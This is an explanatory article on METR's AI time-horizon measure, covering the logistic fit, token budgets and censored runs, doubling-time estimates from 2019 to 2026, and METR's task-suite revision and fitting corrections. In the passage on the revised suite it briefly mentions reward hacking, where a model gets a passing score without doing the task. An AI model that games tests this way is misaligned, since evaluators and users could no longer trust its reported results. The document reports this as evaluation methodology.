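# How fast AI task length is doubling, and how token budgets hide what models can do

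## What task length, doubling time and token budget mean

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, written for METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They found that the time horizon of frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the same kind of measure for cybersecurity. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's chart of time horizons with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development.

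### Human time as a scale

Most AI tests report the percentage of a fixed set of problems that a model gets right. A score of 60% on one set and 30% on a harder one cannot be placed on a common scale. Once models solve nearly everything in a set, which is called saturation, scores on it can barely rise, so researchers write harder problems on which scores start low again. Kwa and colleagues observe that sets are saturating faster and faster, which makes it hard to compare models several years apart.

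"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" labels each task with the time it takes a person. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds, while rewriting a trading simulator to run much faster on graphics processors takes about eight hours. These labels put tasks from quite different tests, and the models that attempt them, on one scale.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. When nobody produces a usable time, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, which Nguyen and Fithian say is the case for 29% of its 228 tasks. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its cybersecurity tasks and estimated the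 rest.

The human time assigned to a task depends a good deal on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Human time is therefore closer to what a competent newcomer needs than an experienced colleague. A long task must also be a connected piece of work. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out.

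The time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Extending a model's task length from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

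### The time horizon

A model attempts every task in the suite several times. Its success rate tends to fall as human time rises, and evaluators fit a curve to that fall:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by b, and each halving raises them by b.

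Suppose a model has h = 5 hours and b = 0.6. On a 10-hour task, its log-odds of success are −0.6, which is a success rate of about 35%. On a 2.5-hour task, the log-odds are +0.6, or about 65%. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, which shorten the task from 5 hours by a factor of about five, so the 80% horizon is about 1 hour.

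That gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of roughly 0.54 to 0.69. The same invented curve would put the 99% horizon at about a minute and a half, but such a figure would be unreliable. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a real 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length.

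Only two numbers describe the whole curve, so results on short tasks affect the estimates for long ones. METR (2026) showed this in a March note on its modelling choices. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had failed a few tasks that take people under 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the fitted curve became steeper. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

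The five hours in a five-hour horizon are the time a task takes a person, though people often read them as the time a model works unattended. METR reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a model could finish a five-hour task in well under an hour. It could also work all night on a one-hour task and fail.

A model can't be relied on for every task shorter than its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR's January note puts horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

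### Doubling time and yearly growth

The doubling time is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double. For two measurements it is

doubling time = elapsed time / log₂( later horizon / earlier horizon )

If the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 8 hours in 21 months, it has doubled three times (log₂ 8 = 3), so the doubling time is 7 months. To estimate the doubling time from many models, researchers plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The doubling time is the number of months it takes the line to rise by one doubling.

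To convert a doubling time of d months into growth per year, raise 2 to the power 12/d.

| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | about 3.3 times |
| 4.3 months | 2.8 | about 6.9 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | about 10 times |

Over two years, a 7-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, while a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about 100.

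Doubling times are less sensitive than horizons to errors in the human task times. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two horizons, and so the doubling time, would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertain human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

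An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would affect recent models more than old ones. METR concedes in its January note that most of its longer tasks lack human timings, so consistently misjudging their length could distort how much the trend appeared to speed up in 2025.

### Tokens, scaffolds and censored runs

Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word. A model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to work on a task. The scaffold is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and shortens the record of earlier steps when it becomes too long for the model to read at once. This cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit.

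One such limit is the token budget, the most tokens a model may use in one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, counts everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Models usually reread the record of their work at each step, so a long run can use millions of tokens even if it produces only a short program.

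In a hypothetical run, a model has to repair a fault that would take a skilled person six hours, and its budget is 1 million tokens. Each step uses 20,000 tokens on average, so the scaffold stops the run after step 50. By then the model has found the fault and rewritten half of the faulty code. It would have finished the repair in ten more steps. The automatic tests run on the half-repaired program, and the evaluator records a failure.

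This run is censored, meaning the evaluator knows that the model had not succeeded by 1 million tokens but not what would have happened at 1.2 million. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) formalizes this by defining T* as the step at which the outcome becomes settled and C as the step at which the budget runs out. The evaluator sees only the smaller of the two, and learns the outcome only if T* comes no later than C. In the invented run, T* is 60 and C is 50, so the outcome stays unknown. Counting the run as a failure assumes it had no chance of succeeding later, which Raghu and colleagues call a pessimistic approximation.

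Censoring can account for most of a model's failures. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one anonymised model reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Another model, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, reached it on only 19% of the tasks it failed.

Some of those runs might have failed even with a larger budget, since some models repeat the same steps until they run out of tokens. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the limits on steps and tokens. One model failed 71 times, and a limit had stopped the run in 59 of those failures, yet raising the token limit made no statistically significant difference to its score. Repeating the tests with different random seeds showed that most of the apparent budget effect was chance variation between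 runs.

A better approach is to plot the success rate against the number of tokens used, which gives a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has reached a plateau, more tokens of the same kind would probably raise the score only slightly.

Evaluators sometimes knowingly set a token budget too low to show all that a model can do. AISI capped its cybersecurity tests at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and said that this understates frontier models' abilities. The Decoder reports that with 50 million tokens, the time horizon across AISI's frontier models rose from about 2 hours to 14. Reports of a time horizon should therefore state the token budget as well as the success rate.

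### Three different upper limits

In discussions of time horizons, "upper limit" can mean three things: the model's ceiling, the length of the longest tasks in the suite, or the top of a confidence interval.

The model ceiling is the best performance a model could reach in a given setup with unlimited tokens. As the token budget grows, the capability curve eventually flattens, and the plateau shows roughly where the ceiling is. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a curve can also flatten because of a limit on turns or time, or a poor scaffold. A plateau is good evidence about a model in the setup tested, but weaker evidence about the model in general.

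The longest tasks in a suite limit the time horizon it can measure, however capable the model is. To locate a 50% horizon, evaluators need tasks that the model fails about half the time. METR's suite of 228 tasks had none longer than 30 hours, and from May 2026 METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A larger token budget cannot fix this and may make the estimate less reliable, because each extra success on a long task removes one of the few failures that constrain the fitted curve. Only longer tasks can extend the range, and METR set out to supply them in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far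 longer than any in the original suite.

The top of a confidence interval reflects statistical uncertainty. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To obtain the interval, METR redraws its task families, tasks and attempts at random many times, refits the curve each time, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. The 20-hour upper limit comes from draws that happened to favour the model. It does not show what the model would achieve with more tokens, because every redraw reuses runs made under the original budget. A larger budget could shift the whole interval upwards, but narrowing it takes more tasks, especially those near and beyond the model's horizon. In the published interval, METR also treats its figures for how long tasks take humans as exact. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty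 in those times makes the intervals 14% wider.

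## METR's 2025 measurement of a seven-month doubling

The seven-month figure dates from March 2025. Kwa and colleagues timed people on 170 tasks, ran models released over six years on the same tasks, and fitted a line to the results. The figure is now out of date because most of those tasks have become too easy for frontier models, but METR and its critics still argue over the choices behind it.

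### The tasks and the people timed on them

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) was the largest of the three sources, with 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These tasks take people between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 tasks, called software atomic actions, are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password.

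METR added these very short tasks late. An exploratory version used only HCAST and RE-Bench, on models released from 2023 onwards. Its result depended heavily on the years included, with the horizon doubling about every six months over the whole period but about every three months in 2024. METR couldn't go further back with those tasks because GPT-3 failed all of them. Adding tasks lasting a few seconds let METR estimate horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extend the record to six years. The combined suite still had a gap between the short tasks and HCAST, where most tasks take people more than four minutes, so horizons inside the gap are less precise.

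For HCAST, contractors worked in the same computer environment as the models while METR recorded their screens. The contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. According to METR, they had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They produced 286 successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because times on a single task are very unevenly spread and because it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did. A little over 20 of the 170 tasks had no usable successful attempt, so METR estimated their length from its own trial runs and similar tasks.

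The other two sources needed different procedures. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and a model succeeded if it matched their average. METR employees did the very short tasks in a custom web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt.

### From success rates to a doubling time

Each model attempted each task eight times, using a scaffold that let it run Python code and shell commands. Some tasks are variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes. Kwa and colleagues weighted each task in a family of n variants by 1/√n, so nine variants count as much as three unrelated tasks. They then fitted a success curve for each model and read the model's 50% horizon from it.

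The time a task takes people predicted model success well across this range. METR's 2025 post announcing the results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reports that the models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about 4 hours.

The table gives a sample of the horizons. Those for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data.

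| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | about 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | about 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | about 18 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |

The horizon grew about 1,500-fold from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is 10.6 doublings in 72 months, or one every 6.8 months. The line fitted through all the frontier models gives nearly the same doubling time, 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days (about five and a half to eight months). That version of the fit also includes OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, which has a horizon of 110 minutes.

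Kwa and colleagues compared three growth curves: linear, which adds the same number of minutes to the horizon every month; exponential, which multiplies the horizon by the same factor every month; and hyperbolic, which accelerates until the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The exponential curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and the other two fitted poorly. A straight line from 2 seconds in early 2019 to 50 minutes in early 2025, for example, would pass through 25 minutes in early 2022, when the best models managed well under a minute.

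METR did not try more flexible curves, because a dozen frontier models are too few to support them. The data also could not have revealed a future levelling-off, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. The comparison is good evidence against linear growth but weaker evidence against growth somewhat faster than exponential. A later reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that several such curves fit equally well. Nguyen and Fithian revise many of METR's individual horizons but do not challenge the exponential trend. They point out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates.

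The models of 2024 and early 2025 suggested faster growth, with a doubling about every four months, but Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from that period and put little confidence in the figure. When METR (2026) revised the task suite the following January, the long-run trend hardly changed, and growth since 2023 still looked faster than that trend.

Token budgets probably did little to lower these horizons. Every model did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving far below METR's limit. The plateaus reflect the scaffolds of the time, though, which Kwa and colleagues say made limited use of extra computing. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so they could have used much more computing and still cost less than the expert.

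### How far to trust the human times

People failed many of the longer tasks, often more than half the time, and METR left those failures out when it calculated task lengths. A contractor's abandoned attempt is censored, just like a model's run stopped by its budget. Dropping such attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the horizons of the models that solve them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that it may have made progress look slower than it was, because it is largest on the longest tasks.

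They had a practical reason for the choice. When they applied their own method to the contractors, they got a human time horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues blame the pay scheme, which made it worthwhile to guess or give up early and move on to a task with better expected earnings. Such failures are a poor measure of how hard a task is.

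A larger difficulty is that the contractors knew little about the code they were working on. One repair to METR's own software, adding simple comments to ten Python files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The models failed it in all of about 30 attempts, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one. However, the contractors often struggled with these repairs because they didn't know the tools involved, whereas the models knew the tools but got lost in the wider codebase. METR also tested only a handful of repairs, so this is weak support for using the contractors' times.

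When Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, the horizon doubled in under three months. They also found an error in the benchmark's human times that varied with task length. Those times are annotators' estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes rated at under 15 minutes. On two fixes rated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, within the estimate.

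The estimates are therefore too low mainly for easy repairs, which lowers the horizons of the weaker models. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than 6 minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1 has a horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. Between the releases of those two models, the horizon doubled almost six times on SWE-bench Verified and 2.6 times on METR's tasks.

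Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, answered critics in METR's January 2026 note. Kwa agrees that the horizon of any single model is imprecise and sees little point in asking whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another. The paper was meant to find the long-run slope, and Kwa still stands by one doubling every six to seven months. On this view, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A line through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give a doubling time of 5.8 months with the first value and 7.3 months with the second, and a line through all the models would change less.

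The argument works because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. If METR had made its longest tasks look twice as long as they are, it would have added one false doubling to ten or eleven real ones. Over a single year, the same mistake could be a third or more of the apparent progress. The evidence for 2025 was also thinner. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models went from a one-hour horizon to a four-hour one that year, and that only 14 tasks had lengths in that range. Kwa concedes that the shortage of longer tasks was becoming a problem. The six-year slope is therefore much better supported than any claim about 2025 alone.

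### Automatic scoring and messy work

A computer program scored every task. This makes it practical to run a model hundreds of times and removes disagreements between graders, but it limits the suite to work whose success a program can recognise. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an outside reading of the results, notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. In that kind of training, a model attempts problems and is adjusted towards whatever earns a reward, so automatically scored tasks can serve directly as training material. Kwa makes the same point in the January note. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which Kwa calls hard.

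Code that passes automatic tests can also be unfit for use. METR's *Notes* report that in March 2026 METR asked maintainers of software projects to review AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it. METR warns against treating this as a hard limit, since better prompting or a round of human feedback might have made some of the rejected code acceptable. Even so, a model with a 50% success rate under automatic scoring could produce usable work much less than 50% of the time.

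Kwa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried to measure how far their tasks differed from ordinary work. They listed 16 features that make a task "messy", such as irreversible mistakes, a changing environment, competition from other agents, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has. HCAST and RE-Bench tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

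Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict, and each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks under an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the suite. This result is the basis for METR's main reply to critics of its tidy tasks, which is that messiness lowers the horizon but does not appear to slow its growth.

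The reply is sound for tasks scoring up to 8, but METR had nothing messier to test. The people who chose the features also already knew what the models of the day found difficult, which Kwa and colleagues admit may exaggerate the penalty. A small experiment showed how hard the effect of messiness is to predict. Kwa and colleagues replaced the file names with meaningless ones in a task that involves finding a fact in a folder of documents, and made the question vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name of a report, found nothing and guessed, while the vaguer question led it to search more widely.

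### Nine other benchmarks

METR's suite could not show whether the trend held outside software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, using scores that others had published. Many of these scores were a single percentage for the whole benchmark, which is not enough to fit both the height and the steepness of a success curve. In those cases METR assumed a steepness of b = 0.6, the average on its own suite, and found the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the originals.

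The human times were much rougher than in the original study. For one set of competition mathematics problems, Kwa attempted 28 and got 24 right. For programming puzzles, he estimated 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems from his memory of preparing for job interviews. For Tesla's driving software, METR converted the distance between human interventions into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. METR describes any single result as fairly noisy.

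| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | not directly comparable | about 20 months |

METR's own suite sat in the middle of the first group, so its four-month doubling since 2024 was not peculiar to the tasks it had chosen. Computer use was improving at a similar rate from a much lower level, about two years behind. METR found no area where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it suspected its sample was biased, because people tend to build benchmarks for skills that seem likely to improve soon. The sample barely covered nursing and management, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

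The study also found that a time horizon makes little sense for some kinds of work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than 2 minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline to 50% would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps than one about a short video. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for more than half the models, b was below 0.25, the value at which doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28.

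### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked beyond benchmarks to tasks people do at work. They took 6,648 tasks from a US government catalogue, wrote up to two concrete examples of each, and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then judged whether a manager would accept each response without edits and estimated how long the task would take a person, usually between 1 and 10 hours.

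The judges accepted 60% of the responses, and length made little difference. The log-odds of acceptance fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human. METR's slope is about 0.6 per doubling, or roughly 2 per tenfold increase, which is about seven times as steep. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of a certain length, METR's slope implies a success rate of about 17% on tasks ten times as long, while the slope in Mertens and colleagues implies 53%. In about half of the job families, acceptance showed no statistically significant decline with length.

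Mertens and colleagues contrast two pictures of automation. In "crashing waves", models go quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to completing nearly all. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on short and long tasks together. The labour-market data fit the rising tide, and newer frontier models improved by about the same amount at every length. Mertens and colleagues read METR's steep curves as evidence of crashing waves in software and research.

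Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, which looks even faster than METR's but results from the flatness of their curve. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, frontier models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. On their curve, a gain of about 0.08 is enough to double the horizon, so those 15 months contain more than five doublings. With METR's slope, the same gain would be less than one doubling, and the doubling time would be about 20 months. Doubling times from curves with such different slopes aren't comparable as measures of the same kind of progress. Mertens and colleagues also report that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which describes the improvement more plainly.

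Some of the flatness may come from the way they collected the data. The judges estimated how long tasks take instead of timing anyone, and random errors in those estimates would make any real relationship look weaker. GPT-4 had also screened the catalogue for tasks that a language model could shorten by at least 10%, which removed much of the work that models cannot do. But the kind of work probably matters too. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope depends on how many steps of a task rely on earlier ones. Debugging a large program involves many such steps, and one early mistake can ruin hours of work, whereas a long document may take a person all day mainly because there is a lot to write. The slope they measured gives a b of about 0.08, far below the 0.25 that METR required in 2025 before treating a time horizon as meaningful.

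## METR's 2026 revision and the spread from seven months to three

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which revised the task suite in January 2026, gives doubling times of 196 days and 89 days. Most of the difference comes from the choice of starting year, and a smaller part from the new tasks. Statisticians inside and outside METR have since refitted the results in many ways, and their work helps show which errors can change a doubling time.

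### The revised task suite

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST, its main collection. METR had left them out of the original study, but they later passed its quality checks. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or a weakness that made reward hacking easy, where a model gets a passing score without doing the task.

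The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This reduced uncertainty most for the strongest models, which had few tasks left to fail. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on the original suite to 2.3 times on the revised one. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate the times for the other 26, so the horizons of strong models now depend more on those estimates.

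At the same time, METR switched its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. To test the effect of the switch, it ran five models on the original tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and the other three showed no significant difference. On the new tasks, the two systems gave almost the same horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. Most of the change in the published horizons therefore comes from the tasks and from chance variation between runs.

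METR ran the new tests on only 14 of the 33 models with earlier estimates. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

### The starting year matters more than the tasks

METR calculated each doubling time from both the original and the revised horizons. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which METR did not give for the shortest period.

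| Period | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth under 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | about 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 17 times |

Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by 87 days on the original suite and by 108 on the revised one. Changing the suite shortens it by about 34 days at most.

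The two whole-period figures agree partly because METR used its old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both calculations. Those models cover the first years of the trend and have far shorter horizons than the rest, so they strongly affect its slope.

The starting year affects the estimated doubling time because growth on the revised tasks was far from constant. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had one of 5 minutes in May 2024, which is half a doubling in 14 months. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 320 minutes, another six doublings in 18 months. The early horizons are uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, but that is small compared with a 64-fold rise. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of the slow period, so it shows faster doubling than one that starts in 2023.

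*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, tested whether a single straight line fits the trend. It compared eight growth curves on METR's revised horizons since 2023. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models available up to a certain date, predicted the horizons of models from the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and one for all other models. Epoch AI found acceleration on METR's horizon and two other measures. Across the three, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI does not settle on a precise growth rate.

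A one-off jump can shorten a fitted doubling time without a lasting change in pace. Suppose a horizon doubles every six months for a year, quadruples overnight, and then doubles every six months for another year. A straight line fitted to the whole two years gives a doubling time of about 3.4 months. If reasoning models brought such a jump, part of the fast growth that METR measured from 2023 or 2024 came from the jump and won't continue.

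Short periods also contain few models, so a handful of releases can change the result. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) used the original suite to estimate a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. With the same suite but several newer models, METR's January trend line from 2024 onwards gave 109 days, shorter than either estimate.

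*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, puts current growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. That means a doubling every 110 days, which falls between METR's revised doubling times for the periods starting in 2023 and in 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time, 3.6 months.

### Lower horizons for GPT-4, higher ones for GPT-5

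The new tasks shortened the recent doubling times because they moved the two ends of the line in opposite directions.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
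| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, released about 29 months apart, task length doubled 4.7 times on the original suite and 5.9 times on the revised one. Those two models alone would give a doubling time of 6.2 months on the original suite and 4.9 on the revised one. The change of software can't explain the fall in GPT-4's measured task length, because METR tested that version on the new tasks in Vivaria.

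The revised doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies just inside the interval around the original estimate. METR warns that this is less reassuring than it seems. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the original suite, so the two results should agree more closely. METR concludes that the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it says that adding more slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. It accepts this change because it considers the new suite better overall.

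### The regularisation mistake

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Alexander Barry explained the mistake in a note for METR later that month. For each model, METR meant to choose the horizon h and the steepness b that made the observed successes and failures most probable. Its code instead looked for the values that gave the highest result for

C × (log-likelihood) − b²

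with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well a curve matches the results, and the b² term penalises steep curves. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and often use it to keep a fit from following noise. Here it made every curve slightly too flat. The corrected code sets C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

Flattening the curve lengthens a strong model's horizon and shortens a weak model's. In an exaggerated example, a strong model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and the suite has few longer tasks. With a slope of b = 0.8, its horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, is 6.7 hours. With b = 0.6, it is 12.7 hours. A weak model that completes 10% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of 8.9 minutes on the steeper curve and 4.7 minutes on the flatter one. The same test results therefore put the two models 5.5 doublings apart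 on the steeper curve and 7.3 on the flatter one.

METR's mistake had the same effect on a smaller scale. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling. The horizon doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the revised suite, so losing a third of a doubling lengthens the doubling time by about 5%, or roughly a week. METR published its January table before the correction, so those doubling times are probably slightly too short.

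### Other curves through the same results

Barry also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, yet models occasionally fail them. Maximum likelihood fitting penalizes each failure by the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve assigned to it, so a failure with a predicted chance of 0.1% counts ten times as much as one with a chance of 50%. A few failures on short tasks were therefore enough to flatten the curve for Claude Opus 4.6.

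Some of Barry's alternatives reduce the influence of these slips. One caps the success rate at 99.5%, since people also seem to fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. Another drops the formula and averages the success rates of tasks with similar lengths. For Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Estimates for models with shorter horizons generally changed less, because the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

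Barry checked the methods by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting its results from the other families. The standard formula did best when all models shared a single value of b. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared value did better on 11.

A shared b makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must double at the same rate. When each model has its own b, noise in the steepness can make the two rates differ. In its January note, METR points out that with separate fits, a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten its curve.

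Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, so Barry recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6, the last model on the trend line, fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to a little over 7. That drop is about three quarters of a doubling, and four public research problems from RE-Bench explain nearly all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on them between 0% and 50% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

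### Equal multiples and equal progress

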